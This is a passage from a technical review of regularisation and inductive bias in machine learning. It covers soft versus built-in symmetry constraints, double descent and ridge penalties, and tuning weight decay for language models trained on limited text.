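They conclude that weight decay is rarely useful as an explicit regulariser, though they didn't test truly large models. This is compatible with the low-rank results, which Kobayashi and colleagues also observed in models trained on each example only once. Two models can have matching loss curves and still compute different functions, so weight decay may well change which solution a single-pass model reaches even if it doesn't reduce overfitting.

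### Three vocabularies for the same choices

Authors divide these techniques in different ways, which makes their claims hard to compare. The oldest of the three schemes is Tom Mitchell's, in which a restriction bias limits the functions a learner can consider and a preference bias ranks them. Mitchell's lecture slides (1997) for the textbook *Machine Learning* illustrate preference bias with ID3, a method for building decision trees that can represent any classification of its inputs but prefers short trees. A learner can have both biases. Riddle (1999), in course notes on the textbook, gives the example of a learner that considers only linear functions, which is a restriction, and tunes the weights with a gradient rule, which is a preference. Riddle considers preference biases more desirable, a view also found in the course notes *Chapter 3* from Montana.

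Wilson's distinction between hard and soft biases nearly matches the one between the two kinds of regularisation, though a soft bias can also come from the architecture, for example from depth in linear networks. Rawski and Heinz doubt that the contrast between soft and hard constraints on learning makes sense, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* responds to them.

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, instead reserve "regularisation" for methods that give up some fit to the training data, and use "inductive bias" for a preference among functions that leaves the outputs on the training data unchanged. They made this distinction because of experiments in which they trained kernel machines, which are linear models on a very large set of fixed features, until they fitted the training data exactly. The models still predicted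 well, and stopping training earlier improved them slightly at most. Giving up fit could not explain this success, so they wanted a separate term for whatever explained it.

| Measure in the running example | Level | Mitchell | Wilson | Belkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing w1 = w2 | Model | Restriction | Hard | No separate term |
| Ridge with λ = 5, which predicts 2.5 instead of 5 | Estimator | Preference | Soft | Regularisation |
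| Gradient descent from zero, run to an exact fit | Estimator | Preference | Soft | Inductive bias |

Sterkenburg and colleagues adopt Belkin's terms and note that both describe preferences in Mitchell's sense, and that what Zhang and colleagues called "implicit regularisation" is inductive bias in Belkin's terms. A statement such as "regularisation doesn't explain why large networks generalise" may therefore be true in Belkin's sense of regularisation and false in the broader one. The Lagrangian approach fits none of the schemes neatly, because it treats some solutions as inadmissible, as a restriction would, although the model can still represent them.

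### Choosing between them

Of these methods, only a built-in restriction can guarantee behaviour on every input, as the predictions at (100, 0) and (0, 100) showed. But in experiments Wilson cites, a soft preference for a symmetry often did as well as building the symmetry in, and did much better when the data had the symmetry only approximately or not at all.

The soft version of a restriction can take more computation than the restriction itself. The convolutional layer in the previous section needs 276,480 multiplications per image, while Wilson's soft version, which keeps all the connections, needs about 31 million. But other restrictions, such as averaging over transformed copies of the input, take more computation than an ordinary model.

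The two kinds of regularisation also differ in how easily they can be audited. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty weakens accountability because lowering its coefficient can pass for routine tuning, whereas anyone who reads the specification can see a change to a stated limit.

| | Restriction on the model | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee on unseen inputs | Yes, for properties built in exactly | None | None; the limit may hold only on training data |
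| Response to more data | The restriction stays in force | Influence fades if the loss is a total | The limit stays in force |
| Cost of a wrong assumption | Error that no amount of data removes | Error that data can often correct | Lost accuracy until someone changes the limit |
| Tuning effort | Choosing and testing architectures | Often several full training runs | Often one run, but may need damping |
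| Ease of auditing | Inspect the architecture | Measure the result; no stated limit to compare it with | Measure the result against the stated limit |
| Computing cost | Lower with shared weights, higher with averaging | Close to ordinary training | 2% to 5% more per run in two small tests |

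## Tests of built-in structure against learned structure

A soft preference can replace a restriction only if training finds the structure the preference favours. To test this, researchers train one network with the restriction, another with a preference for the same property, and a third with neither. The early tests used image classification, and the property was a convolutional layer's local connections and shared weights.

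### Learning where to connect

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, started from a shallow network with one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. Removing the weight sharing gives a locally connected version, and then adding the missing connections gives a fully connected version with 256 million weights. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the fully connected version reached 78.6% accuracy and the locally connected version reached 85.9%.

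Neyshabur then trained the fully connected version with a modified lasso. Each step moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and then sets weights below a threshold to zero. Accuracy rose to 85.2%. The penalty contains no information about images, yet the surviving connections in the first layer mostly ran to small patches of the image, and there were fewer of them than in the locally connected network. A lasso without the threshold reached only 82.5%, so the form of the penalty mattered.

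This penalty would work just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, whereas a convolutional network would lose its advantage. But the penalty gave only part of the benefit of convolution. A deep convolutional network with 1.45 million weights reached 89.8%, while its fully connected counterpart with 256 million reached 63.6%. Neyshabur applied the penalty to the shallow fully connected network but not to this deep one.

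Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, aimed a penalty at convolution itself, and Wilson's case for soft preferences draws on this work. Their method writes each layer's weights as a sum, W = A + B, where A obeys the restriction and B is free. As *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) explains, the prior amounts to a squared penalty on both parts. In its simplest form this is

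‖A‖²/(2a²) + ‖B‖²/(2b²),

with a much larger than b, so that weights in A cost far less than weights in B.

In the running example, the penalty acts like a restriction to equal weights until the data contradict that restriction. Let A be the part with equal weights, and set a² = 100,000 and b² = 1, the values that Finzi and colleagues used in their physics experiments. Given the single observation w1 + 2·w2 = 5, the exact fit with the lowest penalty has both weights at about 1.67, differing by only about 0.00001. When the second observation, x = (1, 0) with y = 1, is added, the model can still return the exact fit (1, 2).

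On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network with this penalty nearly matched a convolutional one. Finzi and colleagues also tried four small tabular data sets, where arranging the inputs as an image makes no sense. The penalised network had a lower average error than the convolutional one on all four, though some of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

### Lifting the restriction during training

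A restriction can also help by giving an unrestricted network a good starting point. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) trained a small convolutional network for 150 epochs (passes through the data) and saved copies along the way. They converted each copy into a fully connected network that computed the same function, then trained it for another 100 epochs with all its connections free to change.

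Converting the convolutional network to a fully connected one before any training gave 62.5% accuracy, compared with 55% to 57.5% for an ordinary fully connected network of the same size that differed only in its initial weights. Converting it after about 20 epochs gave slightly higher accuracy than the convolutional network reached, while converting it near the end of training made no difference. Part of the gain at 20 epochs may come from the learning rate, which was a tenth as large after the conversion.

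The converted networks made little use of their new non-local weights, which made up at most 8% of the total weight norm, against about 97% in the ordinary network. Gradient descent therefore stayed close to the convolutional solutions when it started among them, much as it stays close to its starting point in linear models.

| Experiment on CIFAR-10 | Neither | Preference, or restriction lifted early | Restriction throughout |
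|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur | 78.6% | 85.2% | 85.9% (local), 87.1% (convolutional) |
| Finzi and colleagues | 62.4% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | 55% to 57.5% | 62.5% to just over 72% | 72% |

The rows use different networks and training recipes, so results can be compared only within a row. In each row, ordinary training of a fully connected network found worse solutions than the convolutional ones, although the network could represent the convolutional solutions.

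### How symmetric trained image models are

Vision transformers have replaced fully connected networks as the main alternative to convolution. They cut an image into patches and learn how to combine them, and they match or beat convolutional networks when they have enough data and suitable augmentation. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) asked whether transformers achieve this without translation symmetry or by learning it. They measured how fast a model's output changes as the image begins to shift, a rate that should be zero for a perfectly invariant classifier.

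Across 410 trained models, the more accurate ones were also closer to perfect symmetry. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks and the more flexible designs did not differ significantly in symmetry. Larger models, more data and better training recipes each improved symmetry more than an architectural change designed to improve it.

One reason is that the built-in symmetry of convolutional networks is only approximate. A convolutional layer commutes with shifts by whole pixels, but the layers around it don't. For example, a layer that keeps every second value turns the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 0, but if the row shifts by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1. This effect is called aliasing, and Gruver and colleagues found that the simple nonlinear functions between layers cause it too.

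A model that learned rotation symmetry from data did nearly as well as models with it built in, even on a task where that symmetry matters a great deal. After fine-tuning on randomly rotated digits, a large pretrained transformer had a test error of 1.14%, while six architectures with built-in rotation symmetry ranged from 0.68% to 2.28%. However, models of all kinds were less symmetric on test images than on training images, and even less symmetric on medical images, which look very different. Convolutional networks had no advantage on the medical images either.

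### Exact, approximate and wrong symmetries

Simulated physical systems allow a cleaner test because the experimenter controls how exactly a symmetry holds. Finzi and colleagues compared three kinds of network on a double pendulum and on a task about the inertia of rigid bodies: a strictly equivariant network, whose outputs transform along with its inputs; a network with the soft penalty; and an unrestricted network. When the symmetry was exact, the soft network did about as well as the strict one. When wind or other outside influences made the symmetry approximate, the soft network did best. When the designers deliberately built in a wrong symmetry, the strict network failed and the soft one matched the unrestricted one.

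The results were less consistent on simulated robots, whose symmetries are only partial. With the soft penalty, the error in predicting a swimming robot's state 100 steps ahead fell from 3.9% to 2.75%, but for a four-legged robot it rose from 16% to 20%. In a separate test of robots learning to move, training became unstable for the humanoid.

In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) challenge the finding that strict and soft symmetry are equally good when the symmetry is exact. They classified three-dimensional shapes from 40 categories, using a network that adds unrestricted terms to each symmetric layer and learns how much weight to give them. The weights depend on a running average that compares the layer's data with rotated copies of them. If the data are perfectly symmetric, the average tends to zero and the unrestricted terms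 disappear.

| Network | Accuracy on rotated shapes | Accuracy on aligned shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict symmetry | 68% | 68% |
| Relaxed on a schedule, then restored | 72% | 67% |
| Residual pathway prior | 77% | 89% |
| Learned relaxation | 80% | 90% |

The gap in the last column is large because the aligned shapes all face the same way, which makes orientation informative, and a strictly symmetric network can't use orientation. For the rotated shapes, the most informative comparison is between the strict network and the one with the restored symmetry. Both end in the same model class, so the second network's gain of four points must come from the training process. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) suggests why. A symmetry constraint can divide the loss landscape into separate basins, so training can get stuck in a poor one even though the model class contains a good solution.

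Symmetry can be relaxed with less training time and fewer parameters than Wilson's soft version of a convolutional layer requires. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) relaxes symmetry by adding position information instead of unrestricted layers. Training time and parameter count were almost identical to the strict network's at every width tested, and accuracy was as good or better.

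### Larger data sets and computing budgets

Many researchers expect built-in structure to matter less as data and computing power grow, because a large model can learn the structure for itself. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 described each amino acid by its own frame of reference and a set of angles. AlphaFold 3 replaced this with a network that works directly on the coordinates of atoms (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AlphaFold 3 team had found no benefit from equivariant architectures and used data augmentation instead.

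AlphaFold 3 is weak evidence that removing built-in symmetry improves accuracy, because much else changed at the same time. As *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains, AlphaFold 2's description of structure was specific to amino acids, and dropping it allowed one system to also handle DNA, RNA and small molecules. AlphaFold 3 does show that good structure prediction doesn't require built-in symmetry.

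In a controlled comparison, Brehmer and colleagues trained a standard transformer and an equivariant one to predict how solid objects move and collide, with computing budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard transformer's at every budget. The standard transformer's loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.268), where C is the budget, so it would need about 13 times as much computation to match the equivariant one. But the budgets are theoretical operation counts. Training times for the same count differed by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant code was less efficient, so much of the advantage could disappear in practice.

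The gap was much wider with small data sets, but augmentation with rotated, shifted and reflected copies closed it when training repeated the data thousands of times. When training used each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model still performed better. Augmentation can therefore replace built-in symmetry when data are scarce, but in this experiment it did not reduce the computation needed.

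Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect. They trained networks on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and the forces on atoms. The loss was proportional to C^(−0.14) for an unrestricted network and C^(−0.40) for the best equivariant one, where C is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation therefore reduced the loss by 28% for the unrestricted network and 60% for the equivariant one, so the gap widened with scale. When they trained repeatedly on a small part of the data, augmentation prevented overfitting, but the gap still grew.

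They also tested symmetry as a penalty, by adding the unrestricted network's error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule to its loss. The exponent for computation stayed the same, but each training example took six times as much computation. By their formula, the loss for a given amount of computation was about 29% higher than without the penalty. Training was unstable with a different penalty, based on how the output changes under tiny rotations. These results are evidence against replacing the restriction with a penalty when computation is scarce. However, the first penalty was close to ordinary data augmentation, and they tried only one penalty strength.

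The steeper slope may not be due to symmetry alone. The unrestricted network in this study got worse with depth while the equivariant ones improved, so the networks differed in more than their symmetry. Within the best architecture, a richer representation of directions also improved the slope, even though all the variants were exactly symmetric.

*Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a stronger unrestricted model on data from the same collection. The model was an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters, a type that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had found unstable on this task. With the same training data and computing budget, its accuracy was competitive on some measures with an equivariant network of the type that did best for Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. The benefit of built-in symmetry at scale therefore seems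 to depend heavily on the unrestricted model used for comparison.

### Rotations absent from the training data

An exact restriction has an advantage that may not show up in average test error. If a network is exactly equivariant under rotation, turning the input turns its prediction by the same angle. The right answer turns with it, so the network's error is the same at every orientation, even if all its training examples faced the same way.

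Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, measured how much this matters in small networks that predict the next state of a physical system. Training covered only a limited range of orientations. An unrestricted network's error at the worst unfamiliar orientation was typically 13 times its error at familiar ones in two dimensions and 17 times in three. Augmentation over all rotations reduced this ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46. The equivariant network's ratio was 1.00, as the theorem requires.

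An equivariant network can have the same error at every orientation without that error being low. In three dimensions the network's error was 0.43, on a scale where 1 means predicting no change, and larger unrestricted networks fitted the familiar orientations at least as well. The theorem also assumes that the system is symmetric. When Wang broke the symmetry, the equivariant network's error at unfamiliar orientations rose, but it stayed below the unrestricted network's even when the symmetry was more than half broken.

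### Physical laws as penalties and as built-in rules

A designer can also impose a physical law either by penalising violations or by building it into the network. Even when both versions have the same solution, the penalty can be much harder to train. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and the law says that it never changes. A model with a separate weight for each of 100 moments can learn this by minimising

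(u1 − 1)² + (u2 − u1)² + … + (u100 − u99)².

The loss is lowest when the weight for every moment is 1, but if all the weights start at zero, the correct value has to spread from each moment to the next. With gradient descent on half this loss and a step size of 0.25, 1,000 steps reduce the loss from 1 to 0.025, but u50 is still only about 0.03 and u100 is practically zero. The last weight takes about 15,300 steps to reach 0.5, compared with 166 in a model with ten moments. With the law built in, a single weight covers all the moments, and its error shrinks by a quarter at every step, however many moments there are.

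Physics-informed neural networks learn to solve differential equations from penalties of this kind, and they can fail in a similar way. The network settles near a function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere but doesn't follow from the initial conditions. Its loss is then low even though its predictions are wrong.

Building in a physical law can also make a network harder to scale. If a network predicts a molecule's energy and derives the forces from it, the forces conserve energy whatever the network's weights are. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had their networks predict forces directly instead, because this scales much better, and noted that later fine-tuning can switch to derived forces. Such fine-tuning is another case of training without a restriction and imposing it at the end.

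Sometimes a built-in rule is easy to add and clearly helps. In the experiment on colliding objects, both transformers moved each object as a rigid whole, so even the "non-equivariant" model had some physics built in. Brehmer and colleagues report that in preliminary runs, treating objects as rigid was substantially more accurate than predicting every corner separately.

With enough data, a network can also learn something close to a law without a penalty or restriction. Kreiman and colleagues generated artificial energies that fell with distance r as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴, and checked how the transformer's attention between atoms depended on distance. With little data and a small model, the learned exponents were in the right order but had the wrong values, and they moved closer to the true values as data and model size grew. None of these experiments compares penalising violations of an equation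 with building the same equation in, so the evidence on physical laws is weaker than the evidence on symmetries.

### Data, computing budget and exactness

The amount of data matters most when the alternative to a restricted model is one with no preference among solutions. A designer who can write down a symmetry can usually also generate transformed examples, so scarce data alone is not a strong reason to build the symmetry in. Scarce data is a better reason when training on the transformed examples would take too much compute.

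More data doesn't necessarily remove the equivariant model's advantage in computation. The model had a constant lead in one study, a growing lead in another and no clear lead in a third. Each study compared only a few architectures, so none supports a general forecast for much larger budgets.

Whether the structure holds exactly is a better guide. If it may be wrong or only approximate, a soft preference is safer. If it is exact and the model must work on transformations absent from its training data, the final model should have the restriction built in. The results on rotated shapes suggest that even then, relaxing the restriction during training and restoring it before use can help.

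## Does a larger model stop overfitting when regularisation is tuned?

Premise 1 includes the claim that extra size does no harm once regularisation is tuned. Without tuning, extra size can do a lot of harm. When we fit linear models of increasing size with no penalty, test error often falls, peaks sharply where the number of weights equals the number of examples, and then falls again. This is the double descent mentioned earlier, and neural networks can show it too.

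### Why the error peaks

Suppose the right weights in the running example are (1, 2) and a second observation arrives at the input (1, 2.1). The right output is 5.2, but the measurement comes out as 5.3. The two equations

w1 + 2·w2 = 5 and w1 + 2.1·w2 = 5.3

have only one solution, (−1, 3). A measurement error of 0.1 has moved the prediction at (1, 0) from 1 to −1. The inputs differ by only 0.1 in x2, so the fit has to explain the whole difference of 0.3 between the outputs with that small change.

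If the model also has a third input that is unrelated to the output, but happens to be 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, many exact fits exist again. The one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero, is (0.99, 2.03, −0.05). It predicts 0.99 at (1, 0, 0). The unrelated input improves the fit because small changes to three weights can now absorb the error.

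*Double Descent Demystified* gives the general rule. The singular values of the matrix of training inputs measure how much the examples vary in each of a set of perpendicular directions. For a direction with singular value s, measurement errors add to the error of a new prediction in proportion to

(1/s) × (how strongly the errors line up with that direction) × (how far the new input extends in it).

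| Fit | Smallest singular value | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One observation, two weights | 2.24 | 1 |
| Two observations, two weights | 0.031 | −1 |
| Two observations, three weights | 1.41 | 0.99 |

The smallest singular value tends to be lowest when there are as many examples as weights. Each new example mostly overlaps with directions that earlier ones have covered. When the last of these examples is added, only one direction is still uncovered, and the example usually has only a small component in it. Further examples add to the data in that direction, and further weights give the examples new directions in which to differ.

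The tutorial shows the peak in three real data sets, on life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes. The peak disappeared when any one of the three factors was removed. The errors don't have to be random, because anything the best linear model can't explain has the same effect.

The larger model is more stable but can be less accurate. It learns nothing about directions in which the examples don't vary, and the minimum-norm fit gives those directions no weight. Suppose the right weights are (5, 0) instead, and the measured outputs are 5 and 5.1. At (1, 0), where the right answer is 5, the two-weight model predicts 3 and the three-weight model predicts 0.97. The second descent therefore depends on the right weights lying close to the directions that the training inputs cover.

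### What the best ridge penalty achieves

Ridge regression replaces the factor 1/s with s/(s² + λ). With a small penalty of λ = 0.1, the factor for the weak direction in the two-weight model falls from 32 to 0.3, while the factor for the strong direction hardly changes. The weights become (0.96, 2.02), so the penalty corrects the fit as well as the third input did.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved in 2020 that this works at every size for a certain kind of linear regression. With the best penalty, the expected test error never rises as examples or weights are added. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, add that Nakkiran and colleagues saw the same benefit in experiments with convolutional networks. In the linear case the best strength is

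λ = (number of weights × noise variance) / (squared length of the right weights).

The figures in the table come from the standard formulas for a model with 100 weights, noise of variance 1 and true weights of squared length 4, so the best λ is 25 in every row. Error is the average squared distance between the prediction and the noiseless output, and always predicting zero would give an error of 4. The ridge figures are large-sample approximations.

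| Training examples | Error with no penalty | Error with λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.45 | 3.38 |
| 50 | 3.02 | 2.56 |
| 90 | 10.4 | 1.72 |
| 100 | no finite average | 1.56 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 1.42 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.70 |

Without a penalty, going from 50 examples to 90 more than triples the error. With the penalty, every addition helps.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, that the output is linear in the inputs apart from noise of constant variance, and that λ is set to its best value. For the result on model size, the smaller models are trained on random projections of the full input. The theorem describes the average over many data sets, so it may not hold for a particular one.

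Equal spread among the inputs matters because a single λ may not suit all the weights. Yilmaz and Heckel consider one input with a standard deviation of 1 and a right weight of 1.5, and another with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a right weight of 10. Both contribute equally to the output. But the best penalty on a weight is inversely proportional to its squared size, so the first weight needs a penalty 44 times as strong as the second. If both share one λ, test error can fall, rise and fall again as λ weakens. Yilmaz and Heckel saw this pattern in image classifiers trained with some wrong labels, and in one trained on the standard labels of CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. A search that stops at the first low point may therefore miss a better one. In a two-layer network, penalising the second layer more heavily removed the rise in test error and reduced the lowest achievable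 error.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

The formula gives λ = 0 when there is no noise. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez showed in 2020 that the best λ can be negative, because extra inputs can act as a penalty.

The single-observation example shows how. If we add many weak, irrelevant inputs whose squares sum to 5 in that observation, the squared length of the whole input rises from 5 to 10. The minimum-norm fit then has weights of 5/10 times (1, 2), or (0.5, 1), on the two real inputs, which is the ridge solution with λ = 5. The weak inputs supply the rest of the fit in training, but on new data they take unrelated values and their contributions roughly cancel.

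If the right weights are (1, 2), this model underfits, and any positive ridge penalty makes it worse. With a ridge penalty λ, the weights are 5/(10 + λ) times (1, 2), which is right only for λ = −5. At that value the model predicts 10 at the training input, but this overshoot disappears on new data. Extra size here does harm that no positive ridge penalty can undo, so premise 1 fails for this regulariser. A designer could still fix this by penalising the weak inputs separately.

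The same effect can also help. Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model that fits noisy data exactly can still predict almost as well as possible if its inputs have a long tail of directions in which they vary little (recounted in Hu and Hodgkinson, 2026, *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*). The noise then spreads thinly over many weights that barely affect predictions on new data.

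### What to count instead of weights

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argued in 2023 that double descent looks strange only because its horizontal axis counts raw parameters. They instead measure a model's flexibility by how strongly a prediction depends on the individual training outputs. In the running example, the two-weight model's prediction at (1, 0) is 21 times the first output minus 20 times the second. With three weights, it is 0.11 times the first plus 0.09 times the second. The squares of these coefficients add up to 841 in the smaller model and about 0.02 in the larger one, so the larger model is far less flexible at this input.

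When Curth and colleagues replotted well-known double-descent curves for linear models, trees and boosting against an effective parameter count of this kind, the curves returned to the traditional U shape. On this view, adding weights beyond the threshold makes the fit simpler, and the classical trade-off still holds under a better measure of complexity. The objection is to the explanation of the second descent and doesn't dispute the measured errors.

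Hu and Hodgkinson look for a trade-off among models that all fit the training data exactly, where training error can't help to choose. For minimum-norm fits to n examples, their criterion is

2·log‖w‖ + (1/n)·log det(A·Aᵀ) − log n,

where A is the matrix of training inputs, and lower values are better. The first term measures how well the solution suits the regulariser. The second measures sharpness, meaning how quickly the loss rises when the weights move, and depends on the product of the squared singular values. Adding inputs can never raise the first term, because every solution of the smaller model remains available with zeros for the new weights. It can never lower the second, because each new input adds to A·Aᵀ. The best size is where the sum is smallest, so the criterion gives no general licence to enlarge a model.

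In the running example, going from two weights to three lowers the first term from 2.30 to 1.63 and raises the second from −2.30 to 1.52. The two-weight model, which predicts −1 at (1, 0), therefore scores better on the criterion. The criterion assumes noise-free outputs, and two nearly identical inputs make nearly equal outputs such as 5 and 5.3 very likely. Hu and Hodgkinson report that the two terms help separate good exact fits from poor ones on real data, but this example shows why a designer would still want held-out data.

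### Language models with too little text

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of premise 1 for large networks. In the runs described earlier, their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one with a weight decay of 0.1, the usual default. They then searched for the best weight decay, learning rate and number of passes separately for each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. With the tuned settings, each larger model had a lower loss on held-out text than the one before.

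The tuning had to be redone at each size. When weight decay was fixed at 0.8, the best value for the smallest model, loss no longer fell steadily with size. When the number of passes over the data was fixed at sixteen, also the best value for the smallest model, the gains from size levelled off sooner, because the two largest models did best with eight. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had unusually few and wide layers compared with the 600-million one, which may have contributed to its poor result under the default settings. But it had the same shape in the tuned runs and still reached the lowest loss.

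The tuned losses closely follow the formula

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43. The formula puts the 1.4-billion-parameter model at about 3.47, so all further growth would gain less than 0.04. The best loss under the default decay was 3.75, which means that tuning mattered far more than any size still to come.

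Kim and colleagues did better with ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks trained separately on the same data.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Default weight decay, best size | 3.75 |
| One model, tuned, limit of infinite size | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models, each tuned to be good alone | 3.34 |
| The same, tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
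| Infinitely many models of infinite size | 3.17 |

Every row except the first is an extrapolation, and the last is extrapolated from curves that are themselves fitted. Repeating the single-model runs with other random seeds moved the estimated limit by at most 0.02. Three 300-million-parameter models together already beat 3.43, so this comparison doesn't depend on an estimated limit for the ensemble.

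These results qualify the advice to make the model larger. An ensemble of five such models is a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose five blocks share no connections. A large enough single network could represent something close to it, but training with weight decay doesn't find that solution. Separate training seems essential, since ten networks that Kim and colleagues trained jointly as one model beat a single network by only 0.02. They cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that a single network tends to learn one of several features that would each be sufficient, while separately trained networks learn different ones. Consistent with this, the best members for a large ensemble were trained with half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the data as the best single model. Each member overfits more, but averaging removes much of the damage.

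The good solution doesn't need a large model either. Kim and colleagues generated text with eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, below the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained with tuned weight decay. Ordinary training at this size had not found that solution, even with tuned weight decay. This supports premise 3 more than premise 1.

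### What strong weight decay costs

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how overfitting grows with size. They trained hundreds of language models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes over 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens. Their simplest formula adds one term to the usual estimate of loss from model size and amount of data:

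overfitting penalty = P × (passes − 1) × (parameters / distinct tokens).

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the coefficient P by about 70%, from 0.0231 to 0.0071. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight passes over 200 million tokens, this lowers the penalty from 0.20 to 0.06, although a more accurate formula with four fitted numbers gives 0.135 instead of 0.20. Switching to a more heavily filtered collection of web text changed P by only 5%, so overfitting depended much more on the regulariser than on the choice between the two collections.

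Stronger decay shrinks the penalty, but the penalty still grows in proportion to model size. For eight passes over 200 million tokens, the simple formula gives a best size of about 250 million parameters with a decay of 0.1 and 670 million with a decay of 1.0. Above the best size, a larger model does worse, so tuning once and then enlarging the model isn't enough. This is compatible with the steady gains that Kim and colleagues found, because they raised the decay and reduced the number of passes as their models grew.

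Strong decay raises the loss when text is plentiful. In single-pass training, models with a decay of 1.0 had a higher loss than models with 0.1 at every computing budget. Strong decay helps only when the budget is so large that using it means repeating the text many times or training a model too large for its data. Lovelace and colleagues predicted that, with 250 million distinct tokens, strong decay would start to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then trained the model that their formula recommended for each setting. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

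| Operations | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| 10 × 10¹⁸ | 23.1 | 20.3 |

With the default weight decay, doubling the budget from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations made the result slightly worse. The extra computation went into a model with 3 billion parameters, four times as many as before. With strong decay, the same increase improved the result. When there is more text, stronger decay needs a larger budget before it gives the better result. With 100 million tokens, a decay of 1.0 overtakes 0.5 at about 10¹⁸ operations, but with 400 million tokens it takes more than ten times as many operations.

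The decay values in the two studies are not on the same scale. Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0002 throughout, whereas the tuned rates of Kim and colleagues were 0.001 to 0.003. If the product of learning rate and weight decay is what matters, as D'Angelo and colleagues found for image classifiers, a decay of 1.0 is much weaker in the first study than in the second. Retuning the learning rate might also make strong decay less harmful in a single pass. Lovelace and colleagues caution that their formula leaves out double descent, so we can't tell from these results whether lightly regularised language models would improve again at far larger sizes.

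### A contest with 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest to reach the lowest held-out loss from 100 million tokens of web text, with one track that has almost no limit on computation. When Q Labs built the starting entry, a 1.4-billion-parameter model beat a 2.7-billion one at first, but larger models were better again once they were properly regularised with heavy weight decay. The starting entry had 2.7 billion parameters, used weight decay of 1.6 and some dropout, and reached a held-out loss of 3.402.

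Averaging eight such models lowered the loss to 3.264. By 23 April 2026 contestants had reached 3.001 by using larger ensembles, changing the architecture, and training each model on the previous one's predictions as well as the data. In the track limited to one hour on eight processors, the record on 26 April was 3.195. That track's leading entry had gone back to 1.4 billion parameters by early April. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model gets fewer passes over the data, however well it is regularised.

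In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) lowered the loss further, to 2.987. The method trains a few 1.8-billion-parameter models in short cycles. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate and low weight decay, so that the model moves away from its last solution, and ends with a low learning rate and high weight decay, so that it settles into a new one. The method saves a copy of the model at the end of every cycle. After the first few copies, each new one is also trained to match the predictions of the one before it. It then combines the copies' predictions, weighting each copy by how much it improves the combined prediction on held-out text.

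With 256 passes over the data in total, this reached 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models. Some of the copies that received large weights were not among the best on their own. All these networks had the same 1.8 billion parameters and the same data, so fixing the model class was far from enough to determine the result. Most of the improvement came from finding many different solutions and combining them.

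### Weight decay and later training

Developers usually fine-tune a language model after pretraining, so the lowest pretraining loss may be the wrong target. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of various families and sizes with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning problems. Models with more decay than the default 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning, sometimes despite a higher pretraining loss. Tests on five language tasks and one safety task gave similar results.

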